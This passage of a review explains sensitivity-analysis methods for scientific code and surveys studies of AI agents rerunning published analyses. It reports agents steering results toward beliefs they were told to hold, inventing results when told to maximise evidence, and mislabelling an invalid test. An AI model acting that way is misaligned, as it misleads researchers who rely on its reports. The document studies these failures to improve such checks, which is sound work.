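In *ML-AMPSIT*, Di Santo, He and colleagues (2025) describe a tool that trains seven kinds of machine-learning model as emulators and compares their results. They tested it on a widely used weather model that typically takes several hours per run. The weather model simulated the wind blowing between land and sea on a flat coast over a day and a half. They varied six vegetation settings, such as how much near-infrared light the leaves reflect, by up to 50% above or below their usual values.

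The tool made 100 specifications, spread evenly over the ranges, and wrote each into its own copy of the model's parameter table. Di Santo and colleagues trained each of seven emulators on 70% of the runs and compared its predictions with the other 30%. Four of the emulators gave stable rankings after about 20 runs. Rankings from the other three, all based on decision trees, fluctuated more, but all seven emulators gave stable rankings by 80 runs. Di Santo and colleagues estimate that calculating Sobol indices directly would take at least 4,000 runs.

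The saving is probably smaller for most programs. Three of the four best emulators were linear, so the wind must have responded almost linearly to the settings, and linear responses are easy to learn. Di Santo and colleagues expect more complicated cases to need more runs. They did not do the 4,000 direct runs, so the main evidence for the rankings is that the emulators mostly agreed with each other and accurately predicted runs held back from training. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because all seven learned from the same simulations.

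Too few runs can also make settings appear to interact when they don't. With ten runs, the total-effect indices from the Gaussian process added up to more than 1, which suggested interactions, but with 20 or more the excess mostly disappeared. A linear emulator without interaction terms can't represent interactions. Rewolinski and colleagues found with random forests that a substitute model can also rank the wrong choice first.

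#### When emulators fail

Oakley and O'Hagan say their method is unsuitable for programs whose output changes erratically or in jumps. Laboratory scripts often behave this way. In the example with five patients, dropping the one with 34 bursts moved Y from 2 to −2.5. If a noise limit decided whether to drop that patient, Y would jump at one value of that limit. An emulator fitted to runs on either side of the jump would predict a gradual change between them and could put the tipping point in the wrong place.

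Choices between methods are also hard to emulate, because options such as a mean and a median have no numerical distance between them. A tool can train a separate emulator for each option, but that multiplies the number of runs. Di Santo and colleagues suggest that their tool could compare different physics schemes, but they tested it only on numerical parameters.

An emulator also doesn't solve the problem of linked parameters, which is common when researchers fit a model to data. *Bayesian-calibrated global sensitivity analysis for mathematical models using generative AI* (Wang, 2026) uses generative models to learn these links from the fitted values and applies the method to models of Covid-19 transmission and cancer immunotherapy.

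### Reweighting earlier results

A Bayesian analysis combines a prior, which describes how plausible each value of an unknown quantity is before seeing the data, with a likelihood, which measures how well each value fits the data. The result, called the posterior, is usually a list of thousands of random draws in which more plausible values appear more often. The prior is an analysis choice, and software often supplies a default. Trying another prior normally means fitting the model again, which can be slow.

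Importance sampling reuses the existing draws instead of refitting the model. Each draw is weighted by the new prior's density at that value divided by the old prior's. The likelihood cancels out because the data have not changed. Suppose a Bayesian version of the burst study used a flat prior, which treats all values alike, and produced four draws of the difference between the groups: −1, 1, 3 and 5. A sceptic prefers a bell-shaped prior centred on zero with a standard deviation of 2. The relative weights are about 0.88, 0.88, 0.32 and 0.04. The average difference falls from 2 to 0.56, and the probability that patients have more bursts falls from 75% to 59%.

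The method fails if the new prior favours values that the old analysis rarely drew. With a prior centred on 8, the single draw at 5 would carry 88% of the weight, and the answer would depend almost entirely on it. Even in a real analysis with thousands of draws, a few can still carry most of the weight.

Pareto smoothed importance sampling checks for this by fitting a curve to the largest weights. The curve's shape, k, measures how extreme they are. According to *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015), estimates are very stable if k is below about a third, still useful up to about 0.7, and unreliable above that.

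The R package adjustr uses this check and by default discards the weights when k is above 0.7. adjustr's *Sensitivity Analysis of a Simple Hierarchical Model* applies it to a standard teaching example that combines the effects of a treatment in eight schools. Replacing the flat priors with more informative ones gave a k of 0.57, and the estimated average effect barely changed, from 7.98 to 7.93. The example then replaces the normal distribution assumed for the schools' effects with a distribution that allows more extreme values, in ten versions. All ten had a k between 0.73 and 1.04 and so needed a fresh fit. Reweighting avoided one fit out of eleven, and the check identified the ten that were necessary.

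The same weights can test some numerical settings. *An importance sampling approach for reliable and efficient inference* (2022) uses them to test the accuracy setting of a differential equation solver, and recommends checking whether k settles as the accuracy increases.

#### Small changes to the prior

priorsense, another R package, doesn't need the researcher to propose another prior. Kallioinen, Paananen and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting and diagnosing prior and likelihood sensitivity with power-scaling*, describe how it raises the prior to a power α close to 1. A power above 1 strengthens the prior and a power below 1 weakens it. The weight of each draw is its prior density raised to the power α − 1. The package measures how fast the posterior moves as α changes, and a score of 0.05 or more counts as sensitive. For a standard bell curve, 0.05 roughly corresponds to the average moving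 by 0.3 standard deviations when α doubles.

It then does the same to the likelihood, which is like adding or removing data. If a result is sensitive to both, the prior and the data probably disagree. If it is sensitive to the prior but hardly to the likelihood, the data contain little information about the result.

Kallioinen and colleagues tried this on a model that predicts body fat from 13 simpler measurements, such as age, weight and wrist size. They gave all 13 the same prior, and the estimates looked reasonable. But wrist size had a prior score of 0.12, while none of the other measurements scored above 0.03. Wrists vary much less between people than abdomens do, so the same prior was loose for the abdomen but tight for the wrist. After they adjusted the priors to each measurement's scale and refitted the model, the wrist estimate moved from −1.45 to −1.86.

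The check can miss a prior that matters. Strengthening or weakening a prior doesn't move its centre independently, and it has no effect on a flat prior. In a study of children with ear infections, Kallioinen and colleagues deliberately used an unreasonable prior for how much the children differed. The check flagged the estimate of that variation but not the estimated effects of the drug, even though refitting with reasonable priors changed those effects too. So the absence of a flag is only weak evidence that a conclusion doesn't depend on the prior. Kallioinen and colleagues also warn against adjusting priors until the warnings disappear.

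### Derivatives

A derivative measures how fast Y changes when a parameter changes slightly. Estimating derivatives by rerunning the program takes one extra run per parameter. Automatic differentiation gets all of them from one run and one backward pass. It records each elementary operation during the run, then works back from Y and multiplies the derivatives of the steps along the way. Take a program with three parameters, r, s and t, and two lines:

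u = r × s

Y = u² − 3t

With r = 2, s = 1 and t = 1, the run gives u = 2 and Y = 1. The backward pass starts with the last line, where the derivative of Y is 2u = 4 with respect to u and −3 with respect to t. In the first line, the derivative of u is s = 1 with respect to r and r = 2 with respect to s. Multiplying the derivatives along each path gives the derivative of Y, which is 4 × 1 = 4 for r and 4 × 2 = 8 for s. As a check, raising s to 1.01 changes Y to 1.0804, close to the predicted 1.08.

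Reverse-mode automatic differentiation computes the derivative of one output with respect to every parameter, using one forward and one backward pass through the program. The two passes together usually take only a few times as much computation as an ordinary run, whether the program has three parameters or a million. But the code has to use software that supports automatic differentiation, and long simulations can need a lot of memory to store the intermediate results.

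To compare parameters with different units, Oakley and O'Hagan describe multiplying each derivative by the parameter's standard deviation and dividing by Y's standard deviation. The square of the result estimates the parameter's share of Y's variance. In the original burst formula, if W, T and G could take values between 0 and 1, the derivatives would be 6, −1.5 and −1.5 everywhere. The window's estimated share would then be 89%, the same as its Sobol index.

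In the version with an interaction, Y = 2 + 6W − 3TG, the derivatives with respect to T and G are both zero at the baseline. A tool that calculated derivatives only there would miss both parameters, as one-at-a-time analysis does. Calculating them at several random specifications avoids this.

Thresholds are harder to handle because a burst either passes or doesn't, so a tiny change in the threshold usually leaves the number of bursts the same, and the derivative is zero. The stopping tolerance that distorted the air-pollution estimates would also have a derivative of zero, because the program uses it only to decide when to stop. Programmers can replace a sharp threshold with a gradual one to get a useful derivative, but the tool would then be analysing a slightly different program.

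### Formulas derived from the code

For some programs, a tool can work out how the output depends on the parameters without running the program. *Automated Sensitivity Analysis for Probabilistic Loops* (Moosbrugger, Müllner and Kovács, 2023) does this for loops that involve random draws. One example models a person's risk of infection. In each round, the person is vaccinated with probability v and meets an infected contact with probability c. A new vaccination has a random efficiency averaging ¾. Without one, the old efficiency shrinks by a factor d.

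The method replaces the random steps with their averages. If Eₙ is the average efficiency after n rounds, then

Eₙ₊₁ = d(1 − v)Eₙ + ¾v,

and the average risk in the next round is c(1 − Eₙ). Solving these equations gives the risk after any number of rounds:

risk = c − ¾cv × [1 − (d(1 − v))ⁿ⁻¹] / [1 − d(1 − v)].

Differentiating this formula then gives the effect of a small change in any parameter.

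With v = 0.1, c = 0.7 and d = 0.9, the risk after ten rounds is about 47%. Moosbrugger and colleagues calculate that the derivative of the risk with respect to v is about −1.7, so raising v by one percentage point would lower the risk by about 1.7 points. The formula also works for values of v far from 0.1. With v = 0.5, it gives a risk of 22%, whereas extrapolating linearly from the derivative would give an impossible negative risk.

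The method works only on a narrow range of programs. It handles a single loop, not nested loops, and each step must be a random draw or a polynomial, which uses only addition and multiplication. Any variable that decides between branches must have a limited set of possible values, and no variable may depend on its own square or another non-linear function of itself. Moosbrugger and colleagues relax the last condition for variables that don't involve the parameter in question. When a program meets only the relaxed condition, the method can sometimes derive the sensitivity even if no formula for the output is available.

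A tool can check most of these conditions by reading the code. On 11 test programs that met them, calculating the average value took under two seconds for ten programs and 11 seconds for the other. Calculating the average square, which is needed for the variance, was sometimes much slower, and one calculation hit the two-minute limit.

The burst script would not qualify, because it compares a continuous signal with a threshold and reads its data from a file. Exact analysis is therefore more useful for small models of random processes, such as infections or random walks, than for typical data analysis.

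### Choosing a method

A tool should consider run time first. If the program takes seconds, the tool should simply rerun it, since this requires no assumption about smoothness. If the program is slow because it fits a Bayesian model, and the alternatives are other priors, the tool should try reweighting and refit wherever k is above 0.7. If the program is a short random loop, the tool can try exact analysis first, because a failed attempt takes only a few minutes.

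For other slow programs, the choice depends on the number of parameters and on whether Y changes smoothly.

| Number of parameters | Y changes smoothly | Y can jump |
|---|---|---|
| Up to about 40 | Emulator, tested on held-back runs | Morris screening with few trajectories |
| Hundreds or more | Derivatives at several specifications, then an emulator for the parameters that matter | Change parameters in groups, then split the groups that matter |

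The emulator studies above used between 2.5 and 17 runs per parameter, so ten is a reasonable starting point. A tool can check whether Y is smooth by changing one parameter in small steps and looking for jumps. If an emulator, a derivative or a set of weights suggests that a specification overturns the conclusion, the tool should run the real program on that specification before flagging it.

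## How well do AI agents carry out the whole check?

An AI agent running the whole check has to find a study's analysis choices, propose defensible alternatives, rerun the analysis with them and judge whether the conclusion still holds. Five studies from 2026 tested agents on some or all of this work. Some gave many agents the same data and compared their answers, as other projects have done with human teams. Others had agents list the alternatives to a published analysis and run them.

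### Many agents, one dataset

Bertran and colleagues collected 4,946 analyses from agents built on four models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two versions of Qwen3. Each agent received a dataset, a hypothesis and the exact quantity to estimate, and chose its own methods. One dataset was the football data on red cards. The others came from a trial of whether AI help slows programmers down and from American surveys on television news and political views. An AI auditor read the full record of each run, rejected those with serious faults, such as invented results, and accepted the other 67%.

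The accepted analyses still disagreed, and in the survey data some found a positive effect and others a negative one. Engzell objected that the teams in the immigration study were testing different hypotheses. That objection doesn't apply here, because every agent had to estimate the same quantity.

The instructions also changed the answers. Bertran and colleagues told some agents that the hypothesis was implausible, some that it was plausible, and others to search for the strongest support they could find. The most extreme search instruction was to maximise the evidence by any means. Depending on the dataset, the share of analyses supporting the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher with this instruction than when agents were told the hypothesis was implausible. The auditor rejected more than half of the runs with search instructions and about a fifth of the others, which narrowed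 the gap but did not close it.

In that experiment, telling agents what to believe made only a modest difference. The difference was larger in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026), which used Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 on four disputed questions, including whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. Each agent's instructions described a belief in one paragraph and asked for a rigorous analysis. The agent then tried 100 specifications in ten rounds and reported one of them.

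When agents analysed the link between immigration and attitudes, those with opposite beliefs tended to report opposite effects. The gap between them was 72% as large as the gap between human teams with opposing views who had analysed the same data. A smaller gap remained after Miao and colleagues shuffled the data to remove any link between immigration and attitudes, so the agents' choices alone could produce a gap.

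In the logs, agents with opposite beliefs got nearly identical results in the first round. Their results diverged as they used earlier estimates to decide what to try next, and diverged further when each agent chose which specification to report. For example, two agents got the same negative estimate from a simple regression. The one with anti-immigration instructions treated it as evidence, while the other attributed it to differences between countries and added adjustments. A sensitivity analysis tool can avoid this problem by fixing its list of alternatives before any results are available.

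#### How unusual is a published result?

Miao and colleagues also propose the m-value, the probability that a plausible analysis would give a claim at least as extreme as the published one. They estimate it by having agents write many analyses of the same data. In the burst example, if the eight specifications are equally likely, the baseline difference of 2 has an m-value of 5/8, because five specifications give 2 or more. The largest difference, 8, would have an m-value of 1/8.

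A low m-value suggests that the researcher chose an unusual analysis, perhaps because of its result. The m-value doesn't show whether the conclusion holds under other specifications. The burst baseline looks ordinary by this measure, although one of the eight specifications overturns its conclusion.

In the immigration study, 13.5% of the human analyses fell in the most extreme 5% of the agents' range. Some teams may have chosen their methods because of the results they gave, but the figure would also exceed 5% if people used methods that agents rarely try.

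A pilot experiment by Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, suggests that agents overlook methods that human analysts use. They gave 150 Claude Code agents ten years of trading data on a fund that tracks the S&P 500 and asked how six features of the market had changed. All 150 fitted a trend line with ordinary regression. None tried relative changes, which 58% of human teams had used in an earlier study with similar questions. The wording of the task may have favoured trend lines.

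The choice of method also varied by model. To measure market efficiency, 87% of the Sonnet agents used one family of statistics and all the Opus agents used another. Running many copies of one model therefore adds fewer alternative methods than there are copies.

In the same pilot, the choice between measuring trading volume in dollars and in shares explained 95% of the variation in the agents' volume estimates. Agents that used dollars found a typical rise of 6.1% a year, and agents that counted shares found a fall of 4.6%. Both answers can be right, since the price of a share rose over the period. For market efficiency, the most influential choice explained only 17% of the variation.

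Gao and Xiao then tried to bring the agents closer together. Written reviews by other AI agents hardly changed the spread. Showing the agents the five top-rated reports reduced it within some groups of methods, but mainly because the agents copied the reports. On trading volume, 87% of the agents that had used dollars switched to shares, while 68% of those using shares switched to dollars. If a tool consults several models, it should collect each model's list before any of them sees another's.

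These experiments left the agents free to design an analysis, whereas a sensitivity analysis tool starts from an existing one. Bertran and colleagues came closer to this by giving agents one human team's documented method for the football data and letting them depart from it where they saw good reason. The new estimates clustered around the team's original estimate, and the decisions the team had not documented did not change the conclusion, though this was only one analysis of one dataset.

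### Agents that list and run the alternatives

The 150 agents spent much of their effort rediscovering the same few choices. Gao and Xiao therefore designed a procedure in which one agent lists the choices and separate agents check and run them:

1. An agent reproduces the published estimate from the authors' data and code. If it fails, the process stops.
2. Another agent lists the analysis choices and their options without judging them.
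3. An independent agent rates each option as valid, questionable or invalid, using rules based on the criteria of Simonsohn and colleagues. It combines options for the four to eight choices it considers most consequential, and picks the significance test. It does all this before anyone has run the alternatives.
4. An agent writes and runs a script for every specification in this grid.
5. A different agent reviews the script and sends serious errors back for correction.
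6. Two more agents compare the results with what the authors wrote about each choice, and write the report.

A person checks the published claim and the target estimates before the run begins. Gao and Xiao applied the procedure to ten published studies from a management journal's archive, using Claude Opus 5 for the checking and Claude Fable 5 for most of the coding. Each study cost $28 to $96, and the median study took 3.2 hours of agent time.

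The agents reproduced the original estimates in all ten cases, but the script reviews found five errors serious enough to make the results untrustworthy and about 40 other major ones. One agent had described an invalid shuffling procedure as a randomisation test, and the procedure would have produced plausible numbers. The separate reviewer seems well worth using, since strong models made these errors even with data and code that already ran.

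Gao and Xiao counted a conclusion as surviving in a specification if the estimate had the published sign and a p-value below 0.05. Six of the ten studies illustrate how much survival can vary between conclusions. The table gives each study's main result.

| Study | Specifications with the published sign | Specifications in which the conclusion survives | Main finding of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
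| A | 100% | 30% | The direction is safe, but the effect is about half the published size |
| C | 95% | 3% | Significance disappears when the test allows for treatment having been assigned to whole areas |
| E | 22% | 0% | The published effect comes from comparisons with units that had already been treated |
| F | 100% | 67% | The main result holds |
| H | 77% | 0% | The result depends on which significance test is right |
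| J | 93% | 47% | Nearly all the surviving specifications fail a test for an effect before the treatment |

Study J shows that a conclusion can hold up under many alternative specifications and still be wrong. Ninety of the 91 specifications that supported the conclusion also produced an "effect" on outcomes measured before the treatment, which the treatment could not have caused. A tool that only counted supporting specifications would have rated this study among the safer ones.

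In five of the ten studies, the authors made an explicit robustness claim that their own data did not support. For example, one paper stated that grouping the data differently in the significance test did not change the results, but with that grouping every headline estimate lost significance.

#### A second model repeats the check

Gao and Xiao then had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol run the whole procedure on the same ten studies, without access to the first results. It reached the same overall verdict as the Claude agents on six. On three others, the two systems disagreed about which significance test to use. In study H, for instance, the Claude agents tested how often a new random assignment would give an estimate as large as the real one, and no specification was significant. GPT-5.6 Sol preferred resampling groups of observations, and 38% of its specifications supported the conclusion.

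The last disagreement was over study I, where the treated and untreated groups had already been following different trends before the treatment. The Claude agents adjusted for this in every specification, but GPT-5.6 Sol never listed the adjustment. The conclusion survived in 46% of GPT-5.6 Sol's specifications, compared with 10% of the Claude agents'. Nothing in GPT-5.6 Sol's results would have warned a user that an important option was missing.

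### The same method on 324 finance papers

*An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (Gao and Xiao, 2026) applied a similar procedure to 324 papers, using Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5. The papers study natural experiments, which are events that affect some companies or investors but not others, such as a pilot scheme that changed short-selling rules for only some stocks. The agents estimated 62,409 specifications, with a median of 192 per paper.

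Of the 324 main claims, 306 described an effect in a particular direction. For these, an average of 68% of the specifications had the published sign, and 25% also had a p-value below 0.10. For 23% of the claims, no specification met both conditions.

A single choice decided the result for 50 of the 306 claims, or 16%. Gao and Xiao counted a choice as decisive when the claim held in at least half of the specifications with one option and in no more than 10% with another. In one paper on a state law that took effect at different times, the agents tried three modern methods designed for this situation. The claim held in 100% of the specifications with one method, 81% with another and 2% with the third. When Gao and Xiao shuffled the labels on the options, choices this decisive almost never appeared, so the grid is unlikely to have produced them by chance.

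How to define the outcome, such as which accounting figure to use for investment, was the most influential choice more often than any other kind, but in only 21% of the papers where any choice made a difference. This choice is also hard for a tool to vary safely, because a different outcome may answer a different question. Gao and Xiao excluded options that their AI auditor judged to have changed the question.

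An agent then picked the four to six choices that most threatened each claim and searched the paper for any mention of them. It found no mention of 42% of these choices, and a reason or a check for only 7%. A second agent, running on a different model, reread 20 of the papers and found no mention of 34% of their riskiest choices, compared with 42% for the first agent. The exact figure depends on which agent reads the papers, but both results suggest that a tool would often flag choices that a paper never discusses.

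The 25% figure needs more caution because the agents reproduced only 42% of the main estimates. The claims they failed to reproduce held in an average of 14% of specifications, compared with 41% for the rest. When an agent cannot rebuild a study, an alternative specification might fail because of the rebuilt data, not the original analysis. The 41% is more informative about the original studies, but it may be too high, since an estimate had to be significant to count as reproduced.

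### A cancer registry

Liu and colleagues tested agents on medical research, using 20 published studies based on SEER, a large American cancer registry. They divided the studies' findings into 2,190 claims and asked GPT-5.6 Sol to reproduce each one from the data. It reproduced 77.4%, counting a number as correct if it was within 5% of the published value. About 60% of the 420 failures were due to problems with the data, such as records that are no longer available, and 11% were due to the agent's own errors.

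The robustness check covered only the 579 findings whose claims had all been reproduced. Four models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8, Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3) followed a fixed procedure. Each model selected up to 20 analysis choices per paper and proposed one defensible alternative for each choice, or occasionally two. After a separate review of the alternatives, a coding agent reran the analysis for each one, changing only the relevant choice. Two coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, also looked for consequential choices with less restrictive instructions.

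GPT-5.6 Sol scored each change from 1 to 9, where 7 or more meant that a main conclusion needed major qualification, lost support or reversed. At least one of the six AI analysts flagged 55 of the 579 findings (9.5%) at that level. But 41 of the 55 came from only one analyst.

A study of bone sarcoma produced one of the most serious flags. The original paper had found that, after adjustment, patients' risk of dying from the cancer was not significantly lower in the 2000s or 2010s than in the 1990s. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed selecting patients by the codes for where the tumour started instead of the registry's "Bones and Joints" category. This added 3,974 records and made the reduction in risk significant for both decades. The change received the maximum score of 9.

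A medical expert who checked the database and its manuals found that the records added by the new codes changed the disease being studied, although the codes sound like another way to select the same patients. The expert judged the alternative less defensible than the original choice, so the flag was probably a false alarm. An AI had reviewed the alternative and not rejected it.

### How many flags are false alarms?

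The expert, one of the paper's authors, examined ten results with scores of 7 to 9. In two, including the bone sarcoma case, the alternative was probably less defensible than the original method. Seven others needed only a limited qualification. For example, a paper on a rare breast cancer took a non-significant result to show that patients had no higher risk of other cancers. Codex correctly pointed out that the data could not rule out a higher risk, but the paper already included caveats.

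The tenth flag may be a real problem. A paper had attributed a rise in melanomas of the head and neck mainly to tumours in the nasal cavity. Claude Code compared the trends in nasal and other tumours directly and found no significant difference. The expert wanted a closer reading of the paper and advice from a statistician before deciding.

Nine of the ten flags were therefore false alarms, and the tenth is unresolved. Even if the ten were a random sample, they would be compatible with a false alarm rate anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%. The five studies contain no other direct evidence on false alarms. Gao and Xiao write that their ten management studies are too few to estimate a rate.

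Agreement between models might help separate real problems from false alarms. The melanoma paper had two flagged findings, each flagged by at least two AI analysts. In the bone sarcoma and breast cancer papers, no finding was flagged by more than one. Three cases can't establish a rule, but researchers could easily test the idea on the rest of the 55. Low overlap is usually a good sign in a search because it suggests that the analysts find different things, but if most flags are wrong, it may just show that different models make different mistakes.

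Asking an AI reviewer to remove indefensible analyses looks less promising. In the study by Miao and colleagues, an AI reviewer accepted 86% of the agents' reports, while a majority of human experts accepted 78% of a sample of 40. The AI reviewer and the human majority agreed on 70% of the sample, but if the AI reviewer also accepted about 86% of the sample, they would agree about that often by chance. The study also uses a measure of agreement designed for cases where most items pass, which gives 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The human experts agreed even less with each other, at 0.30, so part of the difficulty is that the AI reviewer has no settled answer to match.

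### Why does finance look fragile and cancer research robust?

The 25% figure for finance is the average share of specifications in which a claim held, while the 9.5% figure for cancer is the share of findings with at least one serious flag. A closer comparison would count the finance claims that failed in at least one specification. Only 12 of the 306 claims held in all of them, so 294, or 96%, would count as fragile. Several differences between the studies help explain the gap between 96% and 9.5%.

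**Number of changes.** The cancer study changed one choice at a time, while most of the finance specifications changed several. Gao and Xiao measured the effect of this on 114 claims that the agents had reproduced:

| Choices changed from the authors' specification | Average share of specifications that keep the claim |
|---|---|
| None | 81% |
| One | 64% |
| Two | 57% |
| Three or more | 47% |

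A one-at-a-time analysis would therefore have made finance look better, but even a single change left many claims without support. The share of claims supported with no changes is below 100% mainly because the agents often replaced the original significance test with a stricter one.

In 43% of the finance specifications, the estimate had the published sign but a p-value of 0.10 or more. These count as failures, although a small change in a p-value can cause them. Many cancer findings cannot fail this way because they are descriptions, such as the average age of patients at diagnosis. The registry table also has about five million cases, which makes many estimates very precise. The bone sarcoma finding, however, was a statement about significance, so extra records could overturn it.

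For 77 of the finance papers, the agents had to replace at least one original data source. Even with the right databases, they used versions from 2026 and often got a different number of observations than the original papers. The cancer study avoided much of this problem by testing only findings it had fully reproduced.

The ten management studies used the authors' own files, which helps separate the effect of the data. Counting only the stronger result where a study had two, an average of 82% of specifications kept the published sign, but only 26% also had a p-value below 0.05. Poor data may therefore explain some of the reversed signs in finance, but significance was fragile even with the right data. The comparison is rough because the management studies had a stricter threshold and were not a random sample.

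Finance papers often study effects several steps away from the event. For example, a change in short-selling rules might affect share prices, then a company's access to money, then its investment. Claims about the most direct effects held in 65% of specifications on average, compared with 26% for claims about effects one step further away, but the first average covers only eight claims. Claims with stronger published evidence also held up better.

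In the finance study, an AI auditor rated every option, and no panel of finance experts reviewed the flags. In the cancer study, a human expert rejected or played down nearly every flag examined, and experts might well do the same to many of the finance alternatives. Gao and Xiao did check whether their auditor had been unfair to authors. Restoring the authors' own options where the auditor had excluded them raised the average share for the affected papers only from 23% to 26%. This check doesn't address the opposite risk, that the auditor accepted alternatives a finance expert would reject.

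Because these differences are so large, the studies don't show that cancer epidemiology is a sounder field than finance. To find out, someone would need to run both procedures on the same papers and have the same experts judge the alternatives, which no one has yet done.

### What the agents miss

None of the five studies measured how many consequential parameters the agents failed to find, although misses are probably more harmful than false alarms.

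The evidence suggests that a single agent misses a lot. In the cancer study, the six AI analysts each flagged between five and 26 of the 55 findings. Some of that difference must come from false alarms, but the omitted trend adjustment in study I was a real gap. A fixed list of choices also misses a lot, as Balaji and colleagues found with the football analyses.

Pooling the lists of several models won't recover parameters that all of them overlook, and models trained on similar text probably overlook some of the same ones. The 150 agents that all fitted the same kind of trend line are a reason for concern, although they came from only one company's models.

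Researchers can measure the miss rate only on programs where they already know which parameters change the conclusion. Gao and Xiao call for a test set that includes robust findings, null results and planted weaknesses. For scientific code, the planted weaknesses could include a loose default tolerance, as in the air-pollution studies, or a filter hidden in another file. Researchers would score an agent on the share of planted weaknesses it found and on its false alarms on the sound programs.

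In one respect, published papers are also easier to check than a laboratory's new script. The models had probably seen most of the finance papers during training, and perhaps criticism of them too, although the agents were forbidden to read critiques while they worked. The finance study checked each paper only once, with a single AI auditor, so its results might differ on another run. All five studies dealt with statistical analyses of existing data, so they provide little evidence about how well agents would find the parameters that matter in a physical simulation or a program that processes brain recordings.

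## How could the check be built into a scientific coding assistant?

The assistant that writes a script is better placed than a later reviewer to list the script's parameters, because it still has the scientist's request and can separate the values the scientist asked for from those it filled in. In the case that led O'Brien to propose highlighting sensitive parameters, the student could have learned from such a list that ChatGPT had set the smoothing window itself.

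But one model should not do the whole job, because a model that overlooks a choice while writing the code will probably overlook it again while listing the choices. The design below therefore gives some steps to a second model, some to the scientist, and the reruns to an ordinary script:

1. The scientist writes the conclusion as a true-or-false test on the output, such as Y > 0, preferably before seeing Y.
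2. The assistant lists the parameters and marks who set each one: the scientist, a library default or the assistant itself. A second model makes its own list without seeing the assistant's, and the tool merges the two.
3. The assistant proposes alternatives for each parameter and says where they come from. The scientist approves, changes or rejects them.
4. The tool saves the test, the parameters and the alternatives in a plan file. Any later change to the file leaves a record.
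5. A fixed script, with no language model in it, reruns the program with each set of values and records every output.
6. The runs start with a cheap Morris screen of all the parameters.
7. The script then runs every combination of the parameters that survive the screen.
8. The code editor highlights the parameters that can overturn the conclusion and shows which alternatives do so.

For the invented burst script, the start of the plan file could look like this:

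```yaml
conclusion: patients have more bursts per minute than volunteers
test: Y > 0
parameters:
  - name: smoothing window
    now: 100 ms
    try: 50 ms
    set by: assistant
  - name: detection threshold
    now: 75th percentile
    try: 90th percentile
    set by: scientist
  - name: people with missing data
    now: drop if any column is empty
    try: drop only if a column used here is empty
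    set by: library default
  # nine more parameters
different question, report separately:
  - one cut-off for everybody
```

The 12 parameters are the ten adjustable values found by tracing back from Y, plus two choices of method, which are how to smooth the signal and whether to compare means or medians. Using one cut-off for everybody arguably changes the question, so the tool would run that analysis separately and not flag it.

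A paper usually reports several conclusions from one script, and the scientist can write a test for each. The extra tests take almost no additional compute, because every run produces all the outputs and the tool can apply all the tests to them.

### Changing the values safely

The fixed script needs a way to put each alternative into the program. It can change a number by editing a configuration file or passing an argument. To change a method, the assistant has to write the alternative code in advance, and that code can break the program, as some of AssumptionMiner's rewrites did.

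Two quick checks before the screen would catch many such errors. First, the script should run the program with every parameter at its current value and confirm that Y matches the original result exactly. Second, it should switch each parameter once and record the value that the relevant function receives. If the plan sets the window to 50 milliseconds but the smoothing function still receives 100, the switch has failed, and without this check the tool would report that the window has no effect.

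The script should also record any run that crashes, with the parameter values that caused it. The assistant can suggest a repair, but the scientist should approve it, since a repair can change what the program computes.

### What does it cost?

Suppose one run of the burst script takes 30 seconds. A Morris screen of 12 parameters with ten trajectories takes 10 × (12 + 1) = 130 runs, or 65 minutes on one processor. All the specifications are fixed in advance, so the runs can be done in parallel. Sixteen processors would finish them in nine rounds of 30 seconds, or four and a half minutes.

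The table adds the other stages, assuming that four parameters survive the screen and that the tool tries three values of each.

| Stage | Runs | One processor | Sixteen processors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline with 20 random seeds | 20 | 10 minutes | 1 minute |
| Morris screen, 12 parameters | 130 | 65 minutes | 4.5 minutes |
| Every combination of four survivors | 81 | 41 minutes | 3 minutes |
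| Optional: 1,000 random draws of all 12 | 1,000 | 8.3 hours | 32 minutes |
| For comparison: Sobol indices for all 12, N = 1,024 | 14,336 | 5 days | 7.5 hours |

The first three stages take just under two hours on one processor and under nine minutes on sixteen, so a scientist could run them on a laptop. The full grid over the four surviving parameters also gives their exact Sobol indices, so the tool doesn't need a separate sampling run.

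The random draws are worth running overnight because they vary all 12 parameters, including the eight that the screen dropped. If the conclusion fails in some draws but never in the grid, the screen probably dropped a parameter that matters.

Approving the alternatives for each parameter will often take the scientist longer than the computer needs to run them. At two minutes per parameter, 12 parameters take 24 minutes of concentrated work. To save some of that time, the tool should first list the parameters that the assistant set, since the scientist may never have thought about them. It could also reuse alternatives that the scientist approved for an earlier script in the same project.

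If a program takes ten minutes to run, the Morris screen needs almost 22 hours on one processor and 90 minutes on sixteen. apsimNGpy runs its crop simulations in parallel because they take up nearly all of the running time. Sixteen copies of a program also need up to sixteen times the memory, which can be the limit for large recordings.

### Skill files

Parts of this design already exist as skill files, which are written instructions an AI assistant can load for a particular task. a5c-ai's *Sensitivity Analyzer*, a skill for business decisions, recommends Morris screening when there are more than ten parameters, then Sobol indices for the most important ones. It also instructs the assistant to include correlations between parameters, document and justify the ranges, and report break-even points, which are tipping points for profit.

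The file's example shows why the order of methods matters. A product sells for 100 (the file gives no currency), costs 60 to make, sells 10,000 units and has fixed costs of 200,000. If profit is the margin times the volume, minus the fixed costs, it comes to 200,000. The example varies the price by up to 20%, the volume by up to 30%, the unit cost by up to 15% and the fixed costs by up to 10%, one at a time. The worst result is zero profit, when the price falls by 20%. But a 15% price cut combined with a 30% drop in volume, both within the ranges, gives a loss of 25,000.

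The example for Sobol indices uses a sample size of 10,000 and computes the interaction of every pair of its three parameters. If 10,000 is the base sample, that means 80,000 runs. Those runs take a moment for a profit formula but four weeks for a 30-second script on one processor, so an assistant that copied the example without checking the script's run time could waste weeks of computing.

Other skill files cover different parts of the work. a5c-ai's *Sensitivity Analysis (UQ)* is for scientific models and names SALib among its tools. Its advice on ranges is to "define appropriate input ranges", which leaves the hardest step to the assistant. MCP Market's *Sensitivity Analysis* covers analysis choices such as excluding outliers, changing the statistical method or handling missing data differently. ClaudSkills' *Swmm Uncertainty* is for one program, the US Environmental Protection Agency's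 storm water model. A file for one program can be much more specific, because the parameters are the same in every study that uses the program.

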